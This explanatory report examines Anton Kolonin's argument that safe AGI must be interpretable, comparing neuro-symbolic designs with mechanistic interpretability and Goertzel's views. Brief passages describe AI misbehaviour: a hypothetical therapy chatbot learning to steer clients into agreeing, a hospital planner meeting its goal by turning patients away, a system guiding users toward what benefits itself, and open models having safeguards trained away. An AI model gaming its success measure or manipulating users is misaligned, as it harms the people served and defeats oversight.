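# Anton Kolonin on interpretable neuro-symbolic AGI and safety

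## Who is Anton Kolonin, and what does he mean by interpretable AI?

Anton Germanovich Kolonin is a researcher and software developer in Novosibirsk, Russia, who works towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can pursue complex goals in many kinds of environment. He holds that people should trust such a system with human life and security only if they can inspect, check and correct what it has learned. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned as very large collections of numbers. Kolonin wants to combine these networks with knowledge expressed as explicit concepts and rules. He calls AI interpretable if people can read its knowledge, and he distinguishes this from AI that is only explainable.

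Math-Net.Ru, a Russian mathematics portal, lists Anton Kolonin as a candidate of technical sciences, a degree he renders in English as a PhD, at Novosibirsk State University. At a conference in March 2018, Kolonin (2018), in *Decentralized AI marketplace SingularityNET, Integrating social intelligence services Aigents*, introduced himself as the founder of Aigents, a project that makes software assistants for finding and filtering information online. He was also “AI and blockchain architect” at SingularityNET, a decentralized marketplace for AI services. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026), which proposes a design for the mind of an artificial agent, still listed both affiliations alongside the university in March 2026. His publications listed by Novosibirsk State University range from automated trading to signs of distorted thinking in patients' narratives. He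 has also written half a dozen articles for a wider public for the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow, and much of his case for interpretable AI appears there.

He is also active in the Russian-speaking community of AGI developers. The community already had Telegram and Facebook groups when it began weekly online seminars in 2020, according to *AGI groups and workshops in Russian*, an Aigents post from that year. That September, Kolonin moderated a seminar, held jointly with Sberbank, on how to measure progress towards AGI. Not all members share his doubts about neural networks. In a poll that Kolonin reported in spring 2023, 37% saw models like ChatGPT as one part of a future AGI with much still missing, 24% saw them as a dead end, and 18% thought AGI had arrived or nearly so.

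Kolonin builds the kind of system he recommends. In *Controlled Language and Baby Turing Test for General Conversational Intelligence* (2020), he described Aigents Language, a simplified substitute for English in which users can ask the software questions, state facts and give orders. Each sentence corresponds to part of a graph of concepts. Aigents had by then used the language for five years. In *Interpretable Natural Language Processing* (2021), he compared Aigents' own model for judging the mood of a text, which he labels "interpretable", with a version of Google's neural language model BERT that had extra training on financial data. He therefore has practical experience with what he proposes, but also a stake in it, because Aigents would have a readable model to offer if customers or regulators came to demand one.

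### Neural networks, symbolic AI and the attempt to join them

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a program repeatedly feeds in examples, compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. What the network learns is stored in these weights, so a network that recognises horses may contain nothing a reader could identify as a statement about hooves. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are very large neural networks whose training begins with predicting text. Shilov, Ponomarev and Smirnov (2023) write in *The analysis of ontology-based neuro-symbolic intelligence methods for collaborative decision support* that neural networks usually need a very large number of examples and that people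 often cannot interpret the result well.

In symbolic AI, knowledge consists of concepts, relations and rules that a person can write and read. MYCIN, a 1970s program, used several hundred such rules to suggest treatments for bacterial infections. According to Turing Post's *AI 101*, early symbolic systems explained their reasoning well and could work with little data, but they struggled with messy real situations and could not really learn on their own.

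Symbolic knowledge often takes the form of an ontology, or knowledge graph, which records the concepts in a subject and the relations between them. An example on Kolonin's 2021 slides groups acetaminophen, Tylenol and aspirin as drugs, “reduce” and “treat” as positive effects, and anxiety as a disease. Given a news item about a study in which acetaminophen seemed to ease existential anxiety, the Aigents software fills in the substance, the diagnosis and the direction of the effect, and anyone can see which words it matched.

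Neuro-symbolic AI combines the two approaches. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (2021) gives the simple example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The system starts with one rule: if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right. A method called PROLONETS turns the rule into a decision tree, then uses the tree to set the initial structure and weights of a neural network. The network then learns by trial and error and can improve on the rule.

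In early 2020, in *Is it Time for Neuro-Symbolic Integration?*, Kolonin presented combining neural networks with symbolic methods as a way to get both the learning ability of the networks and the explainability of the symbolic methods. He compared the two to the systems of thought described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the fast, intuitive System 1 and the slow, deliberate System 2. Kolonin favours two designs. In vertical integration, networks process raw signals and a symbolic layer above them makes the decisions. In horizontal integration, the same knowledge exists in both neural and symbolic form and can pass from one to the other.

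### A definition of AGI that leaves interpretability out

Kolonin takes his definition of AGI from others. In *От узкого и слабого к сильному и общему* (“From narrow and weak to strong and general”), a February talk at the Russian conference OpenTalks.AI, Kolonin (2020) defined general intelligence as “Reaching complex goals in different complex environments, using limited resources and minimizing risks”. He credited several people, including Ben Goertzel, a co-founder of SingularityNET, and Pei Wang, who designed the reasoning system NARS. A year later he also credited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, known for a mathematical theory of ideal agents.

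The wording of the definition has changed since. In late 2022, Kolonin called a shorter version, with no clause about risk, "canonical". His *Challenges for LLM/GPT to achieve AGI*, from late 2024, put more weight on learning by requiring the system to adapt as its environment changes and acquire new behaviour in new environments. He also restated the definition as an optimization problem with very many inputs and outputs, any of which may change, and with time and energy among the quantities to keep low. Kolonin and Krykov still treated it as an optimization problem in March 2026.

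In the 2020 talk, minimizing risk refers to the agent's own risk rather than to safety more broadly. Examples are an animal's risk of not surviving and the Aigents assistant's risk of being banned by websites for sending too many requests. Kolonin and Krykov widen the idea slightly to include threats against the system or the society around it. The definition still does not require that people be able to read what the system knows.

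In his late 2024 article, Kolonin wrote that interpretability “goes beyond the definition of AGI but seems critical to its practical application”, referring to applications that affect human life, health, safety and security. An opaque system could therefore meet his definition of AGI and still be unfit for use in a hospital.

In early 2020, Kolonin had instead reported that the expert community saw explainable AI as one of the problems researchers had to solve before general AI would be possible. His later position is easier to defend because it does not depend on how capable opaque models become.

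### Explaining a decision and reading a model

The early 2020 article used "explainable AI" in two senses. In the ordinary sense, a user can find out why a system made a decision, then approve the decision or rework the system. In what Kolonin called a broader sense, the system can store its knowledge, or at least present it, in a form that people can understand and verify. He thought this could be crucial where errors are so serious that explaining them afterward is not enough. The broader sense is close to what he later called interpretability.

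The separate name appears in a February 2021 talk, again at OpenTalks.AI. In *Обоснование нейросимвольной архитектуры общего искусственного интеллекта на примере обучения с подкреплением* (roughly, “The case for a neuro-symbolic architecture of AGI, with reinforcement learning as the example”), Kolonin (2021) asked whether people can trust what they do not understand, and illustrated the question with an imaginary conversation between a person and a neural network. The person describes a case and asks what to do, and the network gives an instruction that looks wrong. When the person asks why, the network answers only that this is how its training turned out. The person then asks whether they can fix it, and the network replies, “Give me more training data.”

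The network in this sketch has two separate problems. It gives no real reason for its advice, and it provides no way to change one particular thing it has learned. Explainable AI tries to solve the first problem, but even a good explanation wouldn't solve the second. The sketch predates ChatGPT by almost two years, and its first half is dated because chatbots now answer "Why?" at length, though their answers may not match the computation behind the advice. The second half is less dated. Users can correct a chatbot in conversation, but as Kolonin pointed out in late 2024, a different prompt changes the response without changing the model.

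Other slides from the February 2021 talk illustrate the alternative with rules for an agent that plays one-player ping-pong. One rule amounts to moving right when the ball is at the top left, the racket is at the left and the agent is getting no reward. Kolonin uses the rules to make a point about conscious action, but they also show the contrast with the network, because a person can read such a rule, doubt it and replace it without retraining anything.

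Kolonin states the difference most briefly in *Interpretable Natural Language Processing*, also from 2021. Explainable AI, he wrote, lets people locate errors in a model, and interpretable AI lets them fix those errors “with no overtraining”. He probably meant without retraining, since one Russian word covers both. By his figures, software matched human judgement in 76 to 96% of cases. He attributed the rest to the software doing better than the person, typing errors in the training texts, missing data, and the software's lack of human-level intelligence, at 1 to 8% each. More training data may supply what is missing, but it is an indirect way to remove the effects of a typing error.

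His example of explainability on those slides is LIME, a technique that explains individual decisions made by any opaque model. LIME varies the input slightly, records how the model's answers change, and fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around that case. A Novosibirsk student, Rohan Rathore, had applied it to a classifier of film reviews. Kolonin commented that it is better to avoid some errors than to excuse them later.

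By late 2021, Kolonin was emphasizing the timing of explanations. He granted that explainable AI could resolve legal problems by letting companies give satisfactory explanations where the law requires them. But he still considered it an open question whether anyone could interpret a trained model before using it, which mattered because an explanation that comes after people have died does not bring them back. A year later, just before ChatGPT drew wide public attention, he judged that researchers had not adequately solved either explainability or interpretability.

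Kolonin kept this distinction after ChatGPT appeared. In spring 2023 he wrote of “currently insurmountable problems of reliability, verifiability and interpretability” in using such a system as an assistant, because the user cannot tell whether a reply is information or fantasy. He gave his fullest definition in late 2024. Explainable AI, he wrote, can account for a decision after the fact, while interpretable AI also lets people examine the structure and content of the learned model to find out what knowledge it contains and verify it. He called symbolic form “one way” to make this possible, which leaves room for others, but he immediately went on to equate interpretable AI with symbolic AI.

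### The same words in other hands

Many writers use the two words interchangeably, according to a glossary in the trade publication Forkast, which itself separates them much as Kolonin does. Forkast reserves “interpretable” for models that are transparent from the start, such as decision trees. Kolonin uses the word somewhat more broadly, since he would also accept knowledge extracted from a neural network and put into readable form.

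"Explainable AI" became the name of a research field after 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding techniques for explaining opaque models after the fact. In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) argue that black boxes cannot explain anything and that the field avoids this problem by redefining "explanation". Unlike Kolonin, they do not think the field has had even limited success.

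Other researchers use "explainable" for the systems Kolonin calls interpretable. Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024), in *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, call transparent symbolic AI "explicitly explainable", and *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews symbolic and hybrid designs as explainable AI.

The meaning of “interpretability” varies just as much. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) defines it as how well people can make sense of an agent's reasoning, decisions or behaviour, which depends on the audience as well as the machine. A chatbot that explains a decision to its users could do well by that standard even if no one has examined the model.

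*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses "interpretability" to mean mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts. The paper's system uses AI agents to extract and explain features, which are recurring patterns in a language model's internal activity. This use of the term is closer to Kolonin's concern than most because it applies to the learned model itself, although the system starts with a network that nobody designed to be readable.

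In this report, "explainable" and "interpretable" have Kolonin's meanings. Explainable AI can give reasons for a decision after making it, while interpretable AI has a learned model that people can read, check and correct, including before they use it. "Mechanistic interpretability", always written in full, means the study of the inner workings of trained networks.

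## Why does Kolonin think safe AGI must be interpretable?

Kolonin's case for readable models starts from errors that nobody can undo. He has never set the argument out as a series of steps, but his articles for the Russian International Affairs Council add up to something like this:

1. People will want to entrust AGI with matters of human life, health, safety and security.
2. After a fatal decision in such matters, an explanation comes too late.
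3. People must therefore be able to check what the system has learned before they use it.
4. They can check knowledge that takes the form of formal semantics, meaning concepts and relations with exactly defined meanings, as in an ontology.
5. AGI that people can trust with such matters therefore needs a symbolic part.

Kolonin made the point about late explanations in 2021, and added the list of what is at stake and the appeal to formal semantics in 2024.

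Formal semantics may be a good way to make knowledge checkable, but AGI needs a symbolic part only if no other way works well enough. Kolonin hasn't ruled out other ways, so his conclusion depends largely on whether people could learn to read a neural network as it is.

Kolonin's argument was broader in 2018, when he wrote in the Russian International Affairs Council's *Artificial Intelligence* that deep neural networks let people neither validate a decision before carrying it out nor analyse it afterwards. He later granted that explanations given after a decision could satisfy the law, so his argument then depended on the need to check decisions in advance. In late 2022 he connected the unsolved problem with the automation of critical infrastructure. Kolonin (2025), in *Much potential to be tapped in AI cooperation*, an opinion piece for China Daily, named energy, transport, security, government,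 finance and healthcare as fields where AI has to be interpretable.

### Trusting a system without reading it

People already rely on things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because experience showed that it worked. A regulator could likewise test an opaque AI system on many thousands of cases and approve it based on the results.

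The best answer to this comes from Kolonin's definition of AGI. An AGI in his sense has to cope with changing environments, including some that no tester thought of, so a good record on familiar cases is weaker evidence about an AGI than about a pill. This answer applies much less to a narrow system, such as one that only reads chest X-rays.

Waiting for interpretable models can also lead to deaths. In 2021 Kolonin pointed out that restrictions on opaque AI could keep it out of mass diagnostics during the COVID-19 pandemic, when skilled medical staff were scarce. He didn't say how to weigh that loss against the risk of a fatal error. The case for requiring a check before use seems much weaker when patients would otherwise get no diagnosis than when one error could kill many people.

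Another possibility is to leave the model opaque and have a person approve each output. In his 2025 article, Kolonin wrote that systems built on large language models currently need this, and that it reduces their economic value. In 2023 he wrote that operators of automated industrial plants were losing the ability to run them and couldn't cope in emergencies. He doesn't connect the two points, but people who approve an AI's decisions all day could lose their skills in the same way, which would be a more serious problem than reduced economic value. They would get less practice at catching errors as the system became more reliable.

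### The dangers and the remedies

As well as accidents, Kolonin worries about autonomous weapons, which he brings up repeatedly. In 2018 he gave the example of assassin drones that people could 3D-print in a small workshop. In 2021 he wrote that live pilots could no longer compete with AI in simulated air battles, and that people had little ability to explain or predict how autonomous weapons would behave.

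In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Kolonin warned about the dangers of models that generate text, pictures and speech. States and advertisers could use them to mass-produce realistic material to steer public opinion, and criminals could phone victims in a relative's voice. He also warned that a chatbot's owner may manipulate users by hiding advertising in its answers, since a chatbot gives a single answer, while a search engine can show clearly marked advertisements beside its results. He added that people who let machines think for them would have to exercise their minds deliberately, as they now go jogging. In 2024 he added that companies, government agencies and citizens could lose computing infrastructure hosted in a "foreign" cloud.

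Of these dangers, interpretability helps mainly with accidents, and Kolonin needs other measures against misuse. Engineers could use it to find out why a weapon attacks the wrong targets, though it would also help them build one that reliably attacks the targets they want. It does nothing to stop a fraudster, who can misuse a voice-cloning program even if all its rules are readable. Symbolic methods might reduce dependence on foreign clouds, since Kolonin expects them to need less computing power, but that benefit comes from efficiency rather than interpretability.

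In 2021 Kolonin called on Russia, the United States and China to work through the United Nations for a complete ban on developing, deploying or using lethal autonomous weapons systems. In the same article he saw little hope of agreement, because these countries were competing in both AI and arms. In 2023 he wrote that the world's scientists had been unable to stop such weapons and that continuing wars would speed up their development. In 2025 he appealed for joint governance of AGI with China and other like-minded countries, but did not repeat the call for a ban.

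For civilian systems, Kolonin's remedy relies on symbolic knowledge. He argued in 2021 that people in different cultures have different ethical intuitions, and that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, are useless when every option harms someone. He expected countries to pass their own laws for such cases, as they have for personal data. Developers could then build each market's "core values" into the basic layer of the system's knowledge graph. For example, a carmaker might sell the same self-driving car in two countries but give it different priorities in each for an unavoidable crash, and each country's regulator could read those priorities in the graph.

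However, somebody has to choose these values. In the same article, Kolonin warned that corporations and states would use AI to manipulate people for profit and to keep ruling elites in power. Such a government could write its own survival into the core values. Anyone it allowed to read the graph would see this.

### How much goal-setting to delegate

Explicit values are also part of Kolonin's answer to systems that choose their own goals. In 2018 he considered any such system a threat, even a household one, because its goals might conflict with people's and it could pursue them faster than people could respond. He thought humanity had not yet grasped the scale of this danger. He proposed that developers program AI with values instead of rules and control its goals instead of its individual actions.

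By 2023 people in his community saw the ability to set goals as the main thing chatbots lacked. Kolonin agreed that a chatbot only reacts to requests, and outlined a more active system that would guide its user in a direction "necessary and beneficial for the system itself". He asked how far people can delegate goal-setting to AI, and within what limits, but did not answer the question.

Readable goals would help because people could spot a harmful goal and delete it. Goals that look harmless are harder to judge. Suppose a hospital's planning system has the goal of shortening waiting lists. Someone could read that goal and still not foresee that the system would meet it by turning patients away. An inspector would also have to examine the system's plan, and every new plan it made.

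At the time, prominent scientists and business people were calling for a pause of at least six months on systems more capable than GPT-4. Kolonin reported a poll of the Russian-speaking AGI community about bans, but did not say whether he himself agreed with the call for a pause. Respondents could evidently choose several answers, since the shares add up to 115%. Of those who took part, 30% said bans wouldn't help, 24% said no bans were needed, 13% said it was too late and 9% said a ban would be premature. The most popular reason for a ban, cybercrime and AI-based cyberwar, drew 8%, while 4% chose “robots will kill us all”.

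### Can anyone check millions of rules?

Formal semantics is easy to check when there are only a few rules, as with the ping-pong agent on Kolonin's slides. An AGI would need far more. Reading a million rules at one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take almost a year, and the reader could still miss a fault that arises only when two rules that are harmless on their own act together.

Kolonin's best reply is that nobody has to read all the rules. A program can search them for contradictions, or list every chain of rules that could lead to a dangerous dose of a drug. Explicit knowledge has an advantage here because people can phrase their questions in the same terms as the rules, though they still have to think of the questions first.

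A readable rule can also guarantee less than it seems to. The label "pedestrian" in a knowledge graph is only a word that someone attached to a concept. In a vertical design, a neural network identifies pedestrians in the camera image. Even if the rule "brake for pedestrians" passes every check, the car could still hit someone the network misclassifies as a shadow.

d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, offers a way to measure part of this gap. Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist in London, has worked on combining networks with logic for more than twenty years. His method extracts a symbolic description from a network and measures its fidelity, meaning how closely the description matches what the network does. Suppose the description includes the rule that whenever one group of neurons is active, so is another. An expert can then ask what is the smallest change to the first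 group that would make activity in the second unlikely. The answer is only as good as the fidelity of the rule.

Garcez and Kolonin both want safety through knowledge that people can verify, but Garcez wants to start checking earlier. He calls extracting knowledge from a network as large as a language model “a daunting task, if not impossible”. He would therefore extract it from small parts of a network during training, reason formally about it, return the consolidated knowledge to the network in a more compact form and continue training, in a cycle of "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". He expects new data to contradict some of the rules, and further learning to revise them.

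Kolonin's AGI has to keep learning throughout its life, so a check before use may not cover what the system knows months later. A symbolic system partly solves this problem, since people can read each new or altered rule, and inspectors could concentrate on the changes. In a neural network, a round of training may slightly adjust a huge number of weights, and no single adjustment means much.

### Reading the network directly

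Mechanistic interpretability is the most direct challenge to Kolonin's conclusion. If researchers could work out what a trained network has learned by examining its internal parts, people might be able to check an AGI that had no symbolic part. Kolonin leaves some room for this. In 2024 he called the fast, neural kind of thinking uninterpretable because extracting structured knowledge from it "takes extra effort", and mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to do that extraction.

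One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the activity of the first as a combination of a few recurring patterns. Researchers then look for what each pattern responds to. Synthesis AI's blog post *AI Safety III* describes patterns in leading models that correspond to unsafe code, flattery of the user and the Golden Gate Bridge. It also describes work that traces how such patterns combine in a computation. The 2026 system mentioned earlier uses AI agents to handle the large number of patterns.

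Leading developers want such methods too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, begins *The Urgency of Interpretability* by arguing that people can't stop the progress of AI but can influence the order in which they build things. But developers do not yet fully understand their systems. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company was creating intelligence it did not fully understand, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI Chief Scientist*.

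Kolonin can therefore reply that finding some of the concepts in a network is very different from checking everything it has learned. A researcher who finds a pattern for unsafe code can watch for it, but can't conclude that the network contains no other dangerous knowledge. In a purely symbolic system, an inspector has the complete list of rules. This is a good reply, but the hybrid systems Kolonin proposes also contain networks, which are hard to check for the same reason.

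Mechanistic interpretability might complement Kolonin's horizontal design, which needs some way to get knowledge out of a network. Garcez already counts probing a network for human concepts as a form of knowledge extraction. If this works, the symbolic description could become mainly a tool for inspectors, and the AGI itself might run entirely on a neural network. People could then have what Kolonin asks for in the third step without accepting the fifth.

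### Who controls a system that people can read?

A company that understands its AI perfectly can still use it to cheat its customers. Kolonin's answer to this dates from 2018, when he called for open-source AI and for international rules on the openness of algorithms, with independent audits by international bodies, national agencies and private individuals. His examples were two of his own projects, SingularityNET and Aigents, whose personal assistants were supposed to be immune to central manipulation.

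Interpretability can help control a system's owners by making audits more informative. An auditor with access to an opaque model can test it but can't read its knowledge directly, whereas one with access to a knowledge graph may find the rule that favours the owner's products. Auditors still need laws that give them access, and governments willing to enforce those laws against companies the governments may rely on.

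Kolonin's wish to free people from large companies also conflicts with one of his warnings. In 2023 he wrote that smaller, less power-hungry AI would let robots act intelligently without a distant server cluster, and that compact autonomous weapons could follow. In 2024 he wanted AGI to run on a user's smartphone, or at least on a company server in its own country. The 2024 article doesn't mention that an AGI small enough for a phone would also fit in a drone.

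He could defend the more modest half of the wish, since a weapon can't carry a company's server room. He could also point out that large clusters are dangerous because, as the 2023 article noted, they give a strategic advantage to the states with jurisdiction over their owners. A world in which two or three governments control AGI may be no safer than one with many small systems. But he would then have to rely on a ban to keep the small systems out of weapons, and he has never had much confidence that states will agree to one.

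Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET addresses this problem more directly in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a 2026 essay responding to two proposals from leading laboratories. Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, with ways to verify that everyone has stopped. OpenAI wants to continue, with the United States in the lead. Goertzel objects that verification is feasible only if advanced AI needs giant computers that inspectors can find. His own neuro-symbolic system, Hyperon, is meant to run on ordinary machines in many locations, so if it succeeds, inspectors will have no such computers to monitor.

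Like Kolonin, Goertzel thinks symbolic knowledge makes AI safer because people can see what it is doing. They could read Hyperon's chains of inference, search its store of knowledge and follow its improvements as they happen. But while Kolonin wants an AGI to carry the norms of each country it works in, Goertzel thinks it is enough, at first, that the system never destroys or gravely harms humanity, and its other values may be quite alien.

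He also accepts that readability and openness aren't enough. Anyone who downloads an ordinary open model can train away its safeguards and run it independently. Goertzel hopes to prevent this by making Hyperon's intelligence depend on a shared network whose members constantly update its knowledge. Someone could still copy the code, but the copy would lose access to the network's updates and fall behind.

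Goertzel acknowledges that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages elsewhere, and that the network's richest participants might take over its governance. He also imagines a terrorist group with an AGI only a tenth as capable as the network's, which could still be enough to design a biological weapon that kills most of humanity. Kolonin's plan for AGI on local machines lacks even the partial protection of a shared network, because every server would hold a complete working copy.

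## How would Kolonin's neuro-symbolic AGI work?

Kolonin imagines an AGI on a local server that would combine neural networks with symbolic knowledge in one or both of two arrangements. He has described these arrangements in articles and slides since 2020, and in later papers he builds them into designs for a whole artificial mind.

### Networks below, rules above

In vertical integration, neural networks turn signals from cameras and microphones into named things that the symbolic layer can reason about. In 2021 Kolonin suggested several existing systems for that layer. The systems built by Evgenii Vityaev, a Novosibirsk mathematician, and Ben Goertzel use probabilistic logic, while Pei Wang's NARS uses a logic in which experience can overturn any belief.

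Kolonin's slides from that year use reading as an example. The system identifies strokes in a grid of 256 pixels, then letters, words, sentences and finally a meaning. Expectations also pass down from meanings to strokes, so a system that has understood half a sentence could use it to make out a smudged letter.

The arrangement is well known. *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023) calls it "vertical hybrid learning" and gives the example of a network that draws boxes around parts of objects in a photograph. A logic network on top works out how the parts relate to whole objects. The image network stays fixed while the logic network learns.

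Kolonin's latest working system has no neural network in its lower part. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (Kolonin, 2026) describes an agent for the video game Breakout, in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. A hand-written routine looks for patches of pixels that differ from the background, treats them as the ball and the paddle, and passes their horizontal positions to the upper part, which is a graph of situations. Each link in the graph records how useful a step from one situation to the next has been and how often the agent has observed it. A person can find out why the agent moved left by looking up the earlier cases behind the move and the alternatives to it.

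However, the routine works only for Breakout, and Kolonin concedes that it "cannot be considered universal". He hopes to replace it with a layer that learns readable concepts. An AGI would need such a layer for environments that nobody had prepared it for, and learning those concepts may well be harder than anything the symbolic part has to do.

### The same knowledge in two forms

Horizontal integration keeps the same knowledge in both neural and symbolic form. Kolonin (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Experiential Learning*, assigns the neural form to Kahneman's System 1 and the symbolic form to System 2. He expects System 1 to learn slowly but act quickly, and System 2 to do the reverse. Similarly, a learner driver takes a minute to memorise the rule about checking the mirror, but needs months of practice before she does it without thinking.

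The system can transfer rules that System 2 has learned quickly into the network, which then applies them at speed. It can also convert what the network has learned from experience into symbols, which it can check by probabilistic reasoning or share with other agents, for instance in Aigents Language. In his early 2020 article, Kolonin wrote that a system should start from an expert's rules instead of learning by trial and error when errors would be too harmful or when there are too few examples to learn from.

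Kolonin has changed how he describes the relationship between the two systems. In 2020, he described System 2 as a supervisor that dealt with new information and adjusted how System 1 learned. By late 2021, he described them as acting independently "on an adversarial basis" and sharing their experience as they continued to learn. The 2021 article doesn't settle which should prevail when they disagree.

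Other researchers had worked on the transfer long before. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) describes a cycle in which developers translate background knowledge into a network, train the network on examples, reason with it and then extract symbolic knowledge from it. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies, of which 79 extract knowledge from networks, 71 put knowledge into them and 123 build hybrids. Kolonin's version requires more than this cycle, because its symbolic half must be able to learn and act as well as hold a description of the network.

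### Horses, zebras and brown dogs

Kolonin's February 2021 slides illustrate the transfer with a rule for recognising a horse:

(Hooves AND Tail) AND ((White AND Black) OR Brown) ⇒ Horse

A small network with weights of 0.5 and 1.0 is next to the rule, and arrows labelled "Transfer" and "Explain" connect the two. The arithmetic below illustrates how such a network might work and is not Kolonin's own. Each property counts as 1 if the animal has it and 0 if it doesn't.

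- body = 0.5 × hooves + 0.5 × tail
- colour = 0.5 × white + 0.5 × black + 1.0 × brown, capped at 1
- horse = 0.5 × body + 0.5 × colour

The network answers "horse" if the final score reaches a cut-off.

| Animal | Properties | Score | Cut-off 1 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown horse | hooves, tail, brown | 1.00 | horse | horse |
| Zebra | hooves, tail, white, black | 1.00 | horse | horse |
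| White horse | hooves, tail, white | 0.75 | not a horse | horse |
| Brown dog | tail, brown | 0.75 | not a horse | horse |
| Brown frog | brown | 0.50 | not a horse | not a horse |

With a cut-off of 1, the network gives the same answer as the rule for all 32 possible combinations of the five properties. Someone who reads the rule can see, without running anything, that it wrongly accepts a zebra and wrongly rejects a white horse. Changing "White AND Black" to "White OR Black" makes the rule accept the white horse. Excluding the zebra requires a new concept, such as stripes, because nothing in the list distinguishes it from a black-and-white horse. This is the kind of correction Kolonin means when he says that people should be able to fix a model without retraining it.

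If an engineer lowers the cut-off to 0.7 so that the network accepts white horses, it will also accept the brown dog. The rule in the inspector's file will still reject both. The network and the rule will then disagree on 12 of the 32 combinations, so an inspector who approves the rule will not be approving the system in use. More training could have the same effect by shifting the weights, and that change would be harder to notice.

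The altered network can also be described by an exact rule. The rule accepts any animal with hooves, a tail and at least one of the three colours. It also accepts any animal that is brown, or both black and white, if it has hooves or a tail. This rule is clumsier than the original, but a careful reader would still notice that it accepts the dog. With thousands of inputs, an exact rule could easily become too long for anyone to read, and a shorter one would have to omit some of the network's behaviour.

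Measuring fidelity, as Garcez proposes, helps only if the test cases are well chosen. If the test pictures showed only brown horses and brown frogs, the old rule would match the altered network every time. Stan and colleagues recommend reporting faithfulness alongside accuracy, and they list "surrogate drift" as a common pitfall. A surrogate is a readable stand-in for a network, and it goes out of date as the network keeps learning.

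The safest use of horizontal integration is probably to let the symbolic half make the dangerous decisions. The system would then act on knowledge that people have inspected, though somewhat more slowly. Another option is to run both halves and stop whenever they disagree. With the cut-off at 0.7, that would catch the white horse and the brown dog, but not the zebra, which both halves get wrong. The more the two halves share their experience, the more mistakes they will have in common.

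### The architecture with Sberbank

*Cognitive Architecture for Decision-Making Based on Brain Principles Programming* (Kolonin, Kurpatov and colleagues, 2022) sets out a more detailed plan, aimed at practical software. Kolonin's three co-authors came from the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The paper starts from five principles of brain activity, which it illustrates with a person holding a round object with their eyes closed. The brain guesses that it could be an orange, a billiard ball or an apple. The object is too hard for an orange and too light for a billiard ball. It smells of apple, and the person remembers being in a grocery shop. The apple hypothesis comes to dominate, and the brain matches this particular object to its general idea of an apple.

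To do something similar on a computer, the plan uses three methods and a way of setting tasks. One method, probabilistic logical inference, learns rules from records and attaches a probability to each. If records link poor nutrition to a weak immune system, and a weak immune system to infection, the program can deduce that poor nutrition raises the risk of infection. If poor nutrition is also linked to hypothermia, the program may guess that hypothermia and weak immunity are connected, and then look for evidence.

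The method of probabilistic formal concepts finds the categories that such rules are about. In *Brain Principles Programming*, Vityaev, Kolonin and colleagues (2022) observe that the features of a natural kind predict one another, as feathers and beaks do. Their procedure starts with a few features, then adds others that these predict and drops any that they contradict, as long as each change makes the whole set more consistent. The set that remains when no further change helps is the concept. The method found 21 types among 2,784 users of a social network, who were described by 36 characteristics. One type consisted of married women living in their home towns who put family and children first.

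The theory of functional systems comes from the Soviet physiologist Pyotr Anokhin. In the software version, the program predicts the result before it acts, compares the prediction with what happens and adjusts its rules, so it can learn even when outside rewards are rare. (A 2020 architecture paper by Vityaev, Demin and Y. A. Kolonin, who is not Anton Kolonin, draws on the same theory.) Finally, under the task-driven approach, developers describe each task and its success criteria in terms of an ontology of the subject.

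One proposed application is a chatbot that makes a preliminary diagnosis for a psychotherapist. In an invented conversation, a client says that "they" have thrown out the loser. The program provisionally records a dismissal and "personalization", the habit of blaming oneself. It asks about feelings, and the client reports anxiety about a mortgage. Asked whether the dismissal was their fault, the client says no but feels that life is ruined, and the program changes its diagnosis to "catastrophizing". In this vertical design, neural language models may recognise what the client means and word the replies, while the symbolic core selects the next question. A therapist could look up which answer led to each change in the diagnosis.

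The paper also shows how hard it can be to define success. A session that ends without a diagnosis may mean that the program missed the problem, that the client never had one, or that the conversation solved it. Kolonin and colleagues suggest that the program should try to remove every possible diagnosis and then verify that none remains. Towards the end of their example, the program offers the client a complete diagnosis and asks whether it is correct. If the client's confirmation counted as success, a program that learns from success might learn to lead clients to agree with its suggestions. A psychologist who could read the definition of success might notice this in time, but would still have to write a better one.

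The conversation is imaginary, and full testing on real problems was left to later work. The architecture shows how readable parts might fit together, but it gives little evidence of how far they would scale.

### An agent with needs of its own

In the Sberbank design, goals come from whoever sets the task, but Kolonin and Krykov propose an agent with its own needs. Their English paper of March 2026 expands a paper that Kolonin and his co-author published in Russian in 2025. They regard the psyche as the operating system of a person or machine, and intelligence as its decision-making part.

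At any moment, three lists of numbers describe the agent's state: how unsatisfied each of its needs is, what it senses, and what it is doing. The first list is a point in the "space of needs". A separate list, likened to a personality profile, gives the long-term priority of each need. Developers may build in these priorities, or the agent may acquire some of them through experience and social pressure. Multiplying a need's priority by how unsatisfied it is shows how strongly that need motivates the agent. An action earns a reward if it leaves the needs, weighted by priority, less unsatisfied overall.

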